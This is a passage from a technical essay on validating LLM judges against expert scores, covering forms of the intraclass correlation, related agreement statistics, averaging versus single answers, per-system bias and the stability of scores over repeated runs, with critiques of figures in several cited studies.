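The ICC's dependence on spread is reasonable, because one-point errors put more answers in the wrong order when the answers are only one or two points apart. But it means that ICCs from different sets of items are not comparable. In *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, the single-rating ICC on test data ranged from 0.24 to 0.77 depending on the essay topic. Scoring may have been much worse on some topics, or the essays on those topics may have been more alike. The standard deviation of the human scores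 for each topic would help to distinguish these explanations.

The same problem affects comparisons between easy and hard questions. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026) collected 1,200 exam answers in which second-year students wrote Linux commands. Three instructors marked every answer independently. Four language models then marked the same answers twice, once with the instructors' rubric and once without it. Gemini 3.0 Pro with the rubric had the best result, a consistency ICC of 0.888 with the instructors' consensus.

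The researchers also divided the questions into four difficulty levels and concluded that agreement falls as difficulty rises. They recommend human review for the two hardest levels. Their ICCs don't show this pattern clearly. In six of the eight combinations of model and prompt, agreement was higher at level 4, the hardest, than at level 2. Without the rubric, GLM 5 had its highest ICC (0.852) at level 4 and its lowest (0.712) at level 2. Even a steady decline would be hard to interpret, because each level contains different questions and the spread of marks may differ between levels. The average error at each level, together with the spread of the instructors' marks, would be better evidence about which questions need a human marker.

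### Pearson's *r*, Lin's coefficient and weighted kappa

With only two columns, the consistency ICC has a simpler form. Let *s*₁² and *s*₂² be the variances of the expert and evaluator scores, and let *c* be their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Then

*I* = (*s*₁² + *s*₂²)/2 + *c*

*E* = (*s*₁² + *s*₂²)/2 − *c*

and substituting these into the formula gives

ICC(C,1) = 2*c* / (*s*₁² + *s*₂²)

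Pearson's *r*, the ordinary correlation, is *c* / (*s*₁*s*₂), so

ICC(C,1) = *r* × 2*s*₁*s*₂ / (*s*₁² + *s*₂²)

The square (*s*₁ − *s*₂)² can't be negative, so *s*₁² + *s*₂² is at least 2*s*₁*s*₂, and the factor after *r* is at most 1. When *r* is positive, the consistency ICC is therefore at most *r*, and equals it only when the experts' scores and the evaluator's have the same spread. B's scores lie on a straight line against the experts', so *r* is 1, but they have half the spread, so the factor and the ICC are both 0.8.

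In *Transforming Expert Insight into Scalable AI Assessment*, Choma, Sankaranarayanan and Cherukuri compared an LLM judge with experts in learning design on 13 pieces of workplace training material, using 60 expert ratings. They report a Pearson correlation of 0.31 and an ICC that reached 0.94 in "one variant" for certain metrics. These two figures can't describe the same pairs of scores, because with a correlation of 0.31 the consistency ICC is at most 0.31, or 2 × 0.31 / 1.31 = 0.47 for the average of two columns. The absolute-agreement ICC can exceed the correlation only through the small-sample adjustment, which is tiny with 60 pairs.

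Averaging more ratings doesn't explain the gap either. By the Spearman–Brown formula, getting from 0.31 to 0.94 would take about 34 ratings per item, and the study had between four and five. The 0.94 was probably calculated from only some of the metrics or from data arranged differently. The reported p-value of 0.016 for the correlation matches a sample of 60 pairs, so the correlation seems to cover all the ratings. This low correlation is the better guide to how well the judge matched the experts.

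Lin's concordance correlation coefficient adds the squared bias to the denominator:

concordance = 2*c* / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + bias²)

This is nearly the same as the absolute-agreement ICC. For two columns, the ICC(A,1) formula has the same numerator, but subtracts the variance of the errors divided by *n* from the denominator. That small term corrects for the offset that noise would produce by chance, and is why C's absolute ICC of 0.957 is slightly above its Pearson correlation of 0.949.

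Quadratic-weighted kappa, which is common in essay scoring, looks quite different but leads to the same place. It compares the mean squared gap between two raters with the gap expected if their scores were paired at random:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed mean squared gap) / (expected mean squared gap)

The observed gap is the MSE, which equals *s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*c* + bias². Random pairing removes the covariance, so the expected gap is *s*₁² + *s*₂² + bias². Putting these into the formula gives exactly Lin's coefficient if we calculate the variances and covariance by dividing by *n* rather than *n* − 1.

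| Evaluator | Pearson's *r* | ICC(C,1) | ICC(A,1) | Lin's coefficient and weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.952 | 0.941 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.833 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.949 | 0.947 | 0.957 | 0.947 |

A paper that reports an absolute-agreement ICC, Lin's coefficient and quadratic-weighted kappa has therefore measured almost the same thing three times, so close agreement between them is not extra evidence that the evaluator is good. Reporting Pearson's *r*, the consistency ICC and the bias together would be more informative, because compression lowers the consistency ICC but not Pearson's *r*, and the bias shows any offset.

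### Confidence intervals and negative values

An ICC from a small sample can be far from the value that a larger sample would give. Shrout and Fleiss provide confidence intervals for each form of the ICC. For the consistency ICC, the interval is based on the ratio *F* = *I* / *E*. Dividing *F* by a critical value from the F distribution gives a lower limit, multiplying it by a critical value gives an upper limit, and the ICC formula converts both limits to ICCs. For evaluator C, *F* is 37 and the critical value is 9.6, so the 95% interval runs from 0.59 to 0.99. B's interval runs from −0.03 to 0.98, which is too wide to tell us much about its agreement with the experts.

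The table shows the 95% interval around a consistency ICC of 0.70 between an evaluator and a reference score.

| Items | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.43 to 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| 400 | 0.65 to 0.75 |

Quadrupling the number of items roughly halves the width of the interval. These figures assume independent items and roughly normal effects. If 100 answers come from only ten dialogues, the real uncertainty is greater, because answers from the same dialogue tend to share problems.

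With two columns, the estimated ICC is negative whenever the covariance is negative, which means the evaluator tends to give higher scores to the answers that experts score lower. Liljequist and colleagues call a negative value a bad estimate, since a share of variance can't be below zero, and note that it can occur by chance when there are few items. Chance is the most likely explanation for the ICC of −0.15 between two experts in the biomarker study by Yao and colleagues. With 21 items, the consistency formula gives an interval from about −0.54 to 0.29.

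For an evaluator tested on several hundred answers, a clearly negative ICC would need another explanation. The evaluator might reward length, for example, while the experts prefer short answers. Shrout and Fleiss point out that the true correlation between fixed raters can be negative, so a team shouldn't automatically replace a negative estimate with zero. The team should first check that the evaluator's and experts' scales run in the same direction, since a reversed scale would also produce a negative ICC.

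### Cut-offs for a good ICC

Many papers interpret the ICC using labels from a 2016 guideline by Koo and Li. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* summarises these as poor below 0.5, moderate from 0.5 to 0.75, good from 0.75 to 0.9, and excellent above 0.9. An older scheme, published by Cicchetti in 1994, has lower thresholds, with values from 0.40 labelled fair, from 0.60 good and from 0.75 excellent. An evaluator with an ICC of 0.80 is therefore good under Koo and Li's guideline but excellent under Cicchetti's.

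Authors sometimes confuse Koo and Li's cut-offs with Cicchetti's. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* reports an ICC(1,1) of 0.751 and calls it good, but it credits Koo and Li with Cicchetti's cut-offs, under which 0.751 would be excellent.

A bigger problem is that fixed cut-offs can't account for the spread of the items. C drops from excellent to moderate on the Koo–Li scale when the answers become more alike, and returns to excellent when someone adds a blank answer and a perfect one. The labels also don't show uncertainty. With 25 items, the interval around 0.70 in the table above covers poor, moderate and good.

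An ICC is easier to interpret when converted back into points. Suppose the real differences between answers have a standard deviation of 2 on a ten-point scale, and an evaluator has a consistency ICC of 0.75 with a single expert, at the border of "good". The residual variance is then 1.33 per rater, and the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of √(2 × 1.33) = 1.63. Even after correction for any offset, about 95% of the paired scores would lie within 3.2 points of each other. That may be fine for comparing two chatbots over a thousand answers, but it is far too wide for deciding which individual answers a patient sees. Liljequist and colleagues likewise write that whether an ICC is good enough should depend on the intended use.

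Koo and Li's reporting advice is more useful than their labels. They ask authors to report the model, the confidence interval, whether the figure applies to single or average ratings, and whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement. Evaluator studies should also report the number of items and the standard deviation of the expert scores.

### Missing and mistaken labels

Many authors don't report which form of the ICC they used. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies* reviewed questionnaires for cancer patients in palliative care and found that none of the studies that used the ICC reported which version they had calculated. Ten Hove and colleagues warn that, with so many coefficients available, researchers can pick the one with the most favourable result. Readers can't tell whether this has happened if the paper doesn't name the form.

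A label can also contradict the formula beside it. Yan and colleagues describe the ICC for Public-Evaluator as a measure of absolute agreement and label it ICC(3,1). The formula they print is

(*I* − *E*) / (*I* + (*k* − 1)*E*)

with *k* = 2. This is the consistency ICC. The mean square for raters, *R*, doesn't appear in it, so an offset between Public-Evaluator and the experts can't affect the result. McGraw and Wong's scheme does include an absolute-agreement ICC for fixed raters, which may be the source of the confusion, but it uses the ICC(A,1) formula.

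Unless the code differs from the printed formula, the reported ICC of 0.9735 measures consistency, so it does not show whether Public-Evaluator is lenient or harsh. The MAE, MSE and RMSE reported with it do not show this either. Anyone using the evaluator with a fixed pass mark would need to calculate its bias from the individual scores.

Reporting only the absolute form also makes it hard to tell lenient scoring from poor ranking. Liu and colleagues found an ICC(2,1) of 0.012 for their generic rubric. Scores under that rubric were mostly 6.5 to 8.5, while scores under the problem-specific one were about 4 to 6 for the core modelling stages and 2 to 3 for the code. Leniency must therefore explain some of the poor result. If the experts' scores had a standard deviation of 1, the generic scores had one of 0.5, and the average gap was 2.5 points, the absolute ICC would be only about 0.13 even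 if the generic scores ranked every report correctly. A value of 0.012 is so low that the ranking was probably poor as well, but a consistency ICC would have shown whether it was.

Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating all three single-rating forms instead of choosing one in advance. If the three values are nearly equal, there is little sign of an offset. In the essay-scoring study mentioned above, they were identical for every topic. If the consistency form is clearly higher than the absolute form, an offset is likely, and an F-test on the ratio *R* / *E* can check whether the offset is larger than chance would produce. The test may miss a serious offset when there are few items and will detect one too small to matter when there are thousands, so the size of the bias in points is still needed.

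### Whether an offset should count

Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues used the absolute form to compare the instructors with each other and the consistency form to compare the models with the instructors. One of their two reasons for switching is that the four models are the specific systems under test, not a sample from a larger population. This reasoning reflects the confusion that ten Hove and colleagues describe, since an absolute-agreement ICC can also be calculated for fixed raters.

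Their other reason is much stronger. If a model marks every student 0.3 points too low, adding 0.3 to each mark fixes it, but no simple adjustment can correct a model that puts students in the wrong order. An ICC that combines the two errors in one number could lead a team to reject a model that needs only a small correction.

Shrout and Fleiss defended the consistency form on similar grounds against the statistician John Bartko, who had argued that it is never appropriate for raters. They gave the example of a single judge who does all the ratings in a study of correlations. The judge's severity lowers every score equally, so it doesn't affect the correlations. The same is largely true of an evaluator used only to rank chatbots.

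The argument depends on someone making the correction whenever the marks themselves matter. Without the rubric, GLM 5 had a consistency ICC of 0.793 with the instructors, which counts as good on the Koo–Li scale. But its final grades averaged 4.61 out of 10, below the pass mark of 5, while the instructors' grades averaged 5.41. GLM 5 failed 52.9% of the students, compared with 42.5% for the instructors. If the class had 87 students, which would fit these percentages, nine more would have failed under GLM 5's grading.

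The absolute form would hardly have revealed this offset. The study reports a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.773 for the same marks, and since weighted kappa is almost identical to the absolute ICC, the offset lowered agreement by only about 0.02. Most marks were close to zero or the maximum, so the variance between answers was very large compared with the offset. But many students had final grades near 5, where a small change decides whether they pass. Neither form of the ICC can replace reporting the bias and comparing the pass rates.

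Correcting GLM 5's severity may also take more than adding a constant to every mark. The instructors gave full marks to an average of 557 answers, and GLM 5 to only 341. GLM 5 also gave fewer zeros, 292 against 350. Its severity was therefore concentrated among the good answers, and a constant would give credit to worthless answers and push perfect ones above the maximum. Giving GLM 5 the rubric worked better, raising its average grade to 5.00 and lowering its failure rate to 48.3%, though this was still well above the instructors' rate.

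A school that wanted to use GLM 5 without the rubric could keep the individual marks and lower the pass mark for final grades, perhaps to about 4.2. It would have to choose the new pass mark on one group of students and check it on another, because a pass mark fitted to 87 students will partly reflect chance. It would also need some new human marking for each exam, since an offset measured on one set of questions may not apply to the next.

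## Agreement on single answers and agreement on averages

Some evaluator studies calculate the ICC from individual answers, and others average each system's scores first and calculate it from the averages. This choice of what counts as one data point, called the unit of analysis, can turn a mediocre ICC into a nearly perfect one even though the scores are the same.

### What averaging removes

Suppose experts and an evaluator score answers from ten chatbots. Each set of scores has a variance of 1, and the gaps between the evaluator and the experts have a mean of zero and a standard deviation (SD) of 0.8. The variance of the gaps is 0.64, and half of that, 0.32, is the residual variance. The consistency ICC for single answers is therefore 1 − 0.32 = 0.68.

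Now average 1,000 answers for each chatbot. If the gaps are independent, the variance of the average gap is only 0.64 / 1,000 = 0.00064. The real differences between the chatbots don't shrink. If their average scores have an SD of 0.5, and so a variance of 0.25, then

ICC = 1 − (0.00064 / 2) / 0.25 = 0.999

The evaluator hasn't become any better at scoring an answer, and its RMSE on single answers is still 0.8.

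This result depends on the evaluator treating all the chatbots alike. Suppose it adds a point to the score of every answer from one chatbot of average quality, perhaps because it overrates that chatbot's style. That chatbot's average score will then be a point too high, even over a very large number of answers.

| Data point | ICC without bias | ICC with one chatbot favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 0.68 | 0.65 |
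| Average of 1,000 answers | 0.999 | 0.83 |
| Average of 100,000 answers | 1.000 | 0.83 |

The bias is hard to notice in single answers, because it affects only a tenth of them and the random errors are large. Averaging removes the random errors and leaves the bias as almost the only error. An ICC of 0.83 counts as good on the Koo–Li scale, yet the favoured chatbot would probably rank first when it should rank in the middle.

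### Averages in practice

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports agreement on single answers and on each model's average, using the same 300 answers. Crowdworkers and a panel of LLM judges rated each answer on five traits, such as how guarded it was. Depending on the trait, the correlation between the crowdworkers' and judges' ratings was 0.14 to 0.60 for single answers and 0.38 to 0.78 for the averages of the 25 models. Each average covers only about twelve answers, so the averages are still quite noisy.

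A judge that often disagrees with people about single answers can still rank systems well when given more data. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five LLM judges choose the better answer in 4,000 pairs on which people had already voted. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's agreement with single votes was only 0.30 on a chance-corrected scale, but its ranking of the nine systems nearly matched the voters' (a rank correlation of 0.89). Some of the disagreement on single pairs must come from the voters, since each pair had only one vote.

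Other judges ranked the systems less well. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rank correlation of 0.67, and GPT-6 Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off, had 0.17. Voters had a clear favourite in 23 pairs of systems. Opus failed to settle on the voters' choice for 8 of these pairs and Luna for 16, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. Some of these failures probably come from biases towards particular systems. For example, Opus ranked the older Claude Opus 4 fourth of nine, while voters ranked it seventh.

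*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) measured such biases in 48 judge set-ups that scored 63 systems. Most judges favoured Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. Humans ranked GPT-4-0613 27th, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Judges with more uneven biases tended to produce worse rankings (a correlation of −0.56). Since many judges shared the same biases, averaging over several judges would not remove them either.

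### MentalAlign-70k

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) introduces MentalAlign-70k, a benchmark for testing LLM judges on replies to people seeking mental health support. It contains 1,000 conversations with ten replies each, one from the original dataset and nine from language models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, giving 70,000 scores per judge.

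To reduce noise from individual conversations, they averaged each source's scores over the 1,000 conversations before calculating the ICC. They also excluded each judge's scores for its own system, which left nine averages per judge on each attribute. To get 95% intervals, they drew nine sources at random with replacement, recalculated the ICC, and repeated this 1,000 times. The large number of conversations makes each average precise, but the ICC is calculated from only nine data points.

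The table gives the range across the four judges for four of the attributes. The last column is recalculated for single replies from the published MSEs, biases and standard deviations, which cover about 8,900 replies per judge.

| Attribute | Bias | ICC(C,1), averages | ICC(A,1), averages | ICC(C,1), single replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | +0.25 to +0.77 | 0.85–0.95 | 0.48–0.84 | 0.53–0.61 |
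| Empathy | +0.58 to +0.82 | 0.84–0.91 | 0.29–0.50 | 0.44–0.48 |
| Relevance | +0.05 to +0.43 | 0.31–0.73 | 0.14–0.74 | 0.32–0.40 |
| Safety | +0.12 to +0.25 | 0.26–0.69 | 0.12–0.60 | 0.26–0.47 |

The judges were more lenient than the experts, with a higher average score in 26 of the 28 combinations of judge and attribute. The largest gap was 0.82 points, for GPT-4o on empathy.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's empathy scores show how much the unit and the form of the ICC can matter. Its consistency ICC on the averages was 0.906. For single replies, the MSE was 1.181, the bias 0.641, and the standard deviations 0.979 for the experts and 0.720 for Claude, so

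ICC(C,1) = 1 − (1.181 − 0.641²) / (0.979² + 0.720²) = 0.48

The absolute-agreement ICC on the averages was only 0.474. Claude's scores were 0.64 points too high on average, which is more than the SD of the nine sources' average expert scores (about 0.54). Averaging removed most of the other variation but did not reduce this offset. Single replies vary much more, so the same offset lowers their ICC only from 0.48 to about 0.37.

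One source of replies also has a large influence on these figures. Badawi and colleagues describe the nine averages as nine models, but the published means are consistent only if one of the nine is the original dataset's reply. Those means imply that experts gave the original replies about 2.8 for empathy, while the models' averages ranged from 3.62 to 4.60. The original replies account for about two-thirds of the variance between the nine expert averages for Claude. Part of Claude's high ICC therefore comes from separating these much less empathetic replies from the rest, which is easier than ranking the models. About 35% of the random draws would leave the original replies out, which probably helps explain the wide 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.96.

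The ICCs were low on safety, even though every judge had its smallest MSE there. The researchers suggest that current models may lack the necessary expertise, but the sources also differed little, with average expert scores between about 4.4 and 5. Averaging didn't help o4-mini, whose ICC was 0.26 for both single replies and averages. It gave almost every reply a 5, so its averages had an SD of roughly 0.05, compared with 0.22 for the experts. Averaging more replies doesn't remove this kind of systematic compression.

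An average is a poor measure of safety. If 1% of a chatbot's replies were dangerous and scored 1, and the rest were perfect and scored 5, its average would be 4.96, the same as the highest average safety score the experts gave any model in the study.

Badawi and colleagues argue that error measures can hide poor reliability, and they cite an MSE of 0.021 for Claude on empathy as an example. But that number is the residual mean square from the ICC calculation (*E* in the previous section), and it was computed from the averages. Claude's MSE on single replies was 1.181, or an RMSE of 1.09 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is clearly not excellent performance.

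The study's reliability labels need similar care. A judge has "good reliability" on an attribute if the ICC's confidence interval is no wider than 0.355, even if the ICC itself is low. Rahman and colleagues use a similar rule, and in one table they rate an untrained model's ICC of 0.519 on relevance as "Excellent".

### TheraJudge

TheraJudge, the mental health evaluator trained with reinforcement learning, has an ICC(C,1) between 0.879 and 0.989 on the seven attributes. Its RMSE is 0.82 on a five-point scale (an MSE of 0.67). Errors of one point on half of the scores and two points on another 4% would produce about the same RMSE.

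The two results are compatible because they use different units of analysis. The caption of the results table gives nine models per judge, and the appendix adopts the ICC method from MentalAlign-70k, which averages over conversations first. The appendix doesn't mention this averaging, but the numbers support it. TheraJudge's absolute-agreement ICC averages 0.933. For single replies, an ICC that high with an MSE of 0.67 would require scores with an SD of about 2.2, which is above the maximum of 2 on a 1–5 scale.

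The ICC for single replies is probably closer to 0.6, assuming that the expert scores vary about as much as in MentalAlign-70k and that TheraJudge's scores vary as much as the experts'.

| Evaluator | RMSE, single replies | Mean ICC(C,1), averages | Safety ICC(C,1) | Empathy ICC(C,1) | Empathy ICC(A,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 1.17 | 0.623 | 0.145 | 0.616 | 0.602 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.827 | 0.605 | 0.874 | 0.866 |
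| TheraJudge | 0.82 | 0.949 | 0.879 | 0.932 | 0.919 |

The drop in RMSE is the stronger evidence that training helped, because it comes from thousands of replies. The ICCs can move a lot when one of the nine averages changes. For instance, the untrained model had an ICC of 0.870 on understanding and the supervised model had 0.803, although the untrained model's errors were much larger overall.

TheraJudge shows little of the offset seen in Claude. On empathy, its consistency and absolute ICCs were almost equal, at 0.932 and 0.919, while Claude's were 0.906 and 0.474. The untrained model's two ICCs were already close on empathy, so training doesn't explain TheraJudge's small gap there. Training did narrow the gap on relevance, where the two ICCs were 0.519 and 0.263 for the untrained model, 0.760 and 0.695 after supervised fine-tuning, and 0.960 and 0.929 for TheraJudge.

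The safety result is less certain than its ICC of 0.879 suggests. The table gives a 95% interval from 0.561 to 0.958, which is 0.397 wide, but lists the width as 0.901. If the listed width and the upper limit are right, the lower limit is about 0.06. Versions of TheraJudge trained with smaller groups have the same kind of mismatch on safety, so it is probably not a single typo. An appendix table rates the safety result "Poor" because of the wide interval, yet its summary row counts all seven attributes as excellent.

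The abstract gives an ICC range of 0.87 to 0.95, which matches neither form of the ICC in the results table. The table has values up to 0.989 for consistency and from 0.848 to 0.981 for absolute agreement. The upper end of the abstract's range may be the mean consistency ICC of 0.949.

### Choosing the unit

An evaluator used to rank systems should be tested for agreement on averages and for bias towards each system. The test should include systems about as close in quality as the ones the team will compare. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, point out that researchers usually validate LLM judges under conditions quite different from those of model development, and they test judges on systems closer in capability. In the worked example, reducing the SD of the chatbots' averages from 0.5 to 0.05 would lower the ICC from 0.999 to 0.87, even with 1,000 answers each and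 no bias. A bias of 0.1 points towards one of two versions could then easily reverse their order.

A team that will act on single answers needs the error and the ICC for single answers, along with the share of large misses. Rahman and colleagues use TheraJudge's scores to guide the rewriting of individual replies, so the RMSE of 0.82 is much more relevant for that use than an ICC of 0.95 between averages.

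Choosing the best of several replies to the same message requires a third kind of test. Rahman and colleagues write that the ICC captures whether an evaluator keeps replies in the right order within each comparison group, but an ICC calculated from averages over conversations can't show this. An evaluator could correctly score one model's replies as usually better than another's and still misrank them in the conversations where the weaker model gave the better reply. A team can test for this by comparing the evaluator's ranking with the experts' ranking within each conversation, then averaging the results over conversations.

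## Measuring stability over repeated runs

The agreement figures in the previous sections use one evaluator score per answer. Most evaluators can return a different score when they grade the same answer again, so a single run can make an evaluator look better or worse than it usually is.

### Why the score changes

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each token. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

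Suppose an evaluator assigns a probability of 0.6 to a score of 8 and 0.4 to a score of 7. At temperature 1, it returns 7 in 40% of runs. At temperature 0.1, the ratio between the two probabilities rises from 1.5 to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so it returns 7 in fewer than 2% of runs. The chance that ten runs all give the same score rises from under 1% to 84%, although the model's probabilities at temperature 1 have not changed. Stability figures are therefore hard to compare between evaluators run at different temperatures. If an evaluator writes its reasons before the score, sampling can also change the reasons, which may lead to a different score.

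Repeated runs sometimes differ even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) ran twelve LLM judges five times at temperature 0, and agreement between runs was as low as 95.5% for some combinations of judge and prompt.

The remaining variation comes from rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. In standard computer arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding them from right to left gives 0.6. The order can change between runs because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. An evaluator's score can therefore depend on how many other requests reached the server at the same time. According to *Same Request,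 Different Answer* (2026), outputs can change even when a request runs alone, because many servers save their work on the opening part of a prompt and reuse it (prefix caching).

These rounding differences are tiny, so they matter mainly when the model gives several tokens similar probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them on several kinds of processor and found them negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

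Engineers can remove this source of variation, but the model then runs more slowly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how the company Thinking Machines Lab got Qwen3-8B, the base model of Public-Evaluator, to produce identical outputs in 1,000 runs. This cut the number of tokens processed per second by about 61.5%, and later work reduced the loss to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that such slowdowns may be why deterministic serving is largely confined to debugging and verification. A team that scores a few thousand answers on its own machines could probably accept the slower speed.

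Changing the prompt can also change the scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve LLM judges score 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, normally three times each. Sunkavalli also ranked the judges from harshest to most lenient under two wordings of the same rubric. The two rankings matched closely in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but much less closely in English (0.56). If a prompt asks for several scores, their order may matter too, because each score can influence later ones.

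A new model version can cause a larger shift. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average severity changed in all five, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Some providers can change which model a name refers to, so a team may get a new version without choosing it.

### Setting up the test

A stability test should begin with repeated calls that use the same model version, prompt, temperature and output format, with no earlier score in the context. These settings should be the ones the team will use in practice. Repeating some of the calls at temperature 0 then shows how much of the variation comes from sampling and how much from the server.

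It makes sense to test new wordings or versions only after measuring the ordinary variation between runs, because any effect they have is added to that variation. If an evaluator's scores for an answer have a standard deviation (SD) of 0.5 between runs, the difference between one score with the old wording and one with the new has an SD of 0.5 × √2 = 0.71, even if the new wording has no effect. A one-point change on one answer is therefore weak evidence. Over 100 answers, the average shift has a standard error of only 0.07, so an average shift of 0.3 points would be hard to explain by chance.

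The test answers should cover the range of quality that the evaluator will meet. If the scores will decide which answers pass, the team should add extra answers near the pass mark and report them separately. Some answers are much less stable than others, so scoring 300 answers three times usually gives a better estimate of average stability than scoring 100 answers ten times. More runs help find answers whose scores change only occasionally. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) tried up to ten runs and found about the same level of self-agreement as with three, as expected, since extra runs estimate the same quantity more precisely.

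The team should also count outputs that contain no usable score, because leaving them out can make an evaluator look more stable than it is. The test set in the public health study has 100 answers, but the published rates for the untrained Qwen3-8B fit a total of 96 better, so the model may have failed to give a usable score for four answers.

A team can re-score a fixed set of answers at regular intervals to detect version changes. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest change would have required about 100 essays.

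### Four measures of stability

The identical share is the proportion of items that get the same score in every run. The mean within-item SD is the standard deviation of each item's scores across runs, averaged over the items. The large-swing share is the proportion of items whose highest and lowest scores are more than 3 points apart.

The fourth measure is a run-to-run intraclass correlation (ICC). It uses a table like the one for raters, but with a column for each run:

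run-to-run ICC = item variance / (item variance + run variance)

Here the item variance is the variance across items of the evaluator's long-run average score, and the run variance is the variance across runs of its scores for a single item, averaged over items. There is no reason to expect the second run to be harsher than the first, so the one-way form, ICC(1,1), is suitable, and the other single-rating forms should give almost the same result.

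In the example below, three evaluators score four answers three times each.

| | Evaluator D | Evaluator E | Evaluator F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 2, 3, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Answer 2 | 5, 5, 6 | 5, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Answer 3 | 7, 7, 7 | 7, 7, 7 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Answer 4 | 9, 8, 9 | 9, 9, 3 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Identical share | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Mean within-item SD | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Large-swing share | 0% | 25% | 0% |
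| Run-to-run ICC | 0.97 | 0.60 | Undefined |

D is more dependable than E because its scores never move by more than a point, although E has a higher identical share. F is perfect on the first three measures even though it gives every answer a 4. Its ICC is undefined because the calculation divides zero by zero. If F occasionally returned a 5 at random, its ICC would be close to zero, but its identical share could still be above 90%.

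The run-to-run ICC exposes F because it takes into account the differences between items, but it doesn't show whether those differences are related to quality. An evaluator that scored answers purely by word count would have an ICC of 1.

The identical share also falls as the number of runs rises. If an evaluator gives an answer its usual score nine times out of ten, three runs will all agree about 73% of the time, but ten runs will all agree only 35% of the time. The large-swing share tends to rise, because more runs give more chances for an extreme score, so neither figure is comparable between a three-run study and a ten-run study. The proportion of pairs of runs that agree doesn't tend to rise or fall with the number of runs.

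### Public-Evaluator over ten runs

Yan and colleagues scored their 100 expert-rated public health answers ten times with each evaluator. The published rates are consistent with 600 separate scores, six for each answer. The table shows eight of the fifteen evaluators. The third column gives the average SD among the scores that changed, calculated by dividing the mean SD by their share of all scores.

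| Evaluator | Identical share | Mean SD | Mean SD of changed scores | Large-swing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-Evaluator | 55.3% | 0.28 | 0.62 | 3.7% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 32.6% | 0.42 | 0.63 | 4.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 30.7% | 0.36 | 0.52 | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.7% | 0.32 | 0.51 | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 35.9% | 0.32 | 0.50 | 1.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 46.3% | 0.32 | 0.60 | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.5% | 0.77 | 0.88 | 20.5% |
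| Clinical-Judge | 48.7% | 0.48 | 0.94 | 10.7% |

Public-Evaluator had the highest share of identical scores across runs and the lowest mean SD of all fifteen models. Four general models had fewer large swings, though GLM-4.7 had only one fewer among 600 scores. Fine-tuning made score changes less frequent than in the untrained Qwen3-8B, but not much smaller.

The all-or-nothing accuracy scores for multiple-choice questions may explain some of the large swings. Breaking the swings down by dimension would show how many of Public-Evaluator's 22 large swings come from these scores.

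Public-Evaluator's standard temperature is 0.1. If any of the other models ran at a higher temperature, that would explain part of Public-Evaluator's lead. Yan and colleagues turned prefix caching off for the test but have it on in their standard configuration, so stability in ordinary use may be slightly different.

They attribute the instability of explicit reasoning models to the models' long analyses. Their results give this only limited support. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was considerably more stable than DeepSeek-V3.2, with an identical share of 28.5% and a mean SD of 0.45.

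Stability and agreement with experts did not always go together. DeepSeek-V3.2 had an ICC of 0.95 with the experts, although only one in eight of its scores stayed the same over ten runs and one in five had a large swing. Clinical-Judge, a prompted judge based on the work of Croxford and colleagues, had the second-highest share of identical scores among the fifteen evaluators but an ICC of only 0.36.

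Yan and colleagues probably calculated DeepSeek's ICC of 0.95 from some kind of average, which would hide much of the variation between runs. The ICC almost certainly doesn't describe single scores, because with DeepSeek's mean squared error (MSE) of 4.83, an ICC that high would require nearly all the scores to be 0 or 10, even if bias accounted for as much of the error as possible.

### How much of the error is run noise

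Let *m* be the evaluator's long-run average score for an answer and *y* the reference score. In a single run the evaluator returns *m* + *e*, where *e* averages zero over many runs. The squared error is

(*m* + *e* − *y*)² = (*m* − *y*)² + 2(*m* − *y*)*e* + *e*²

The middle term averages zero over runs, and the average of *e*² is the run variance. Averaging over all the items then gives

expected single-run MSE = MSE of the long-run average score + run variance

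If an evaluator returns 5, 7 and 9 equally often for an answer with a reference score of 6, the squared errors are 1, 1 and 9, which average 3.67. This average is the sum of the squared error of the long-run average score of 7, which is 1, and the variance of the three scores, which is 2.67.

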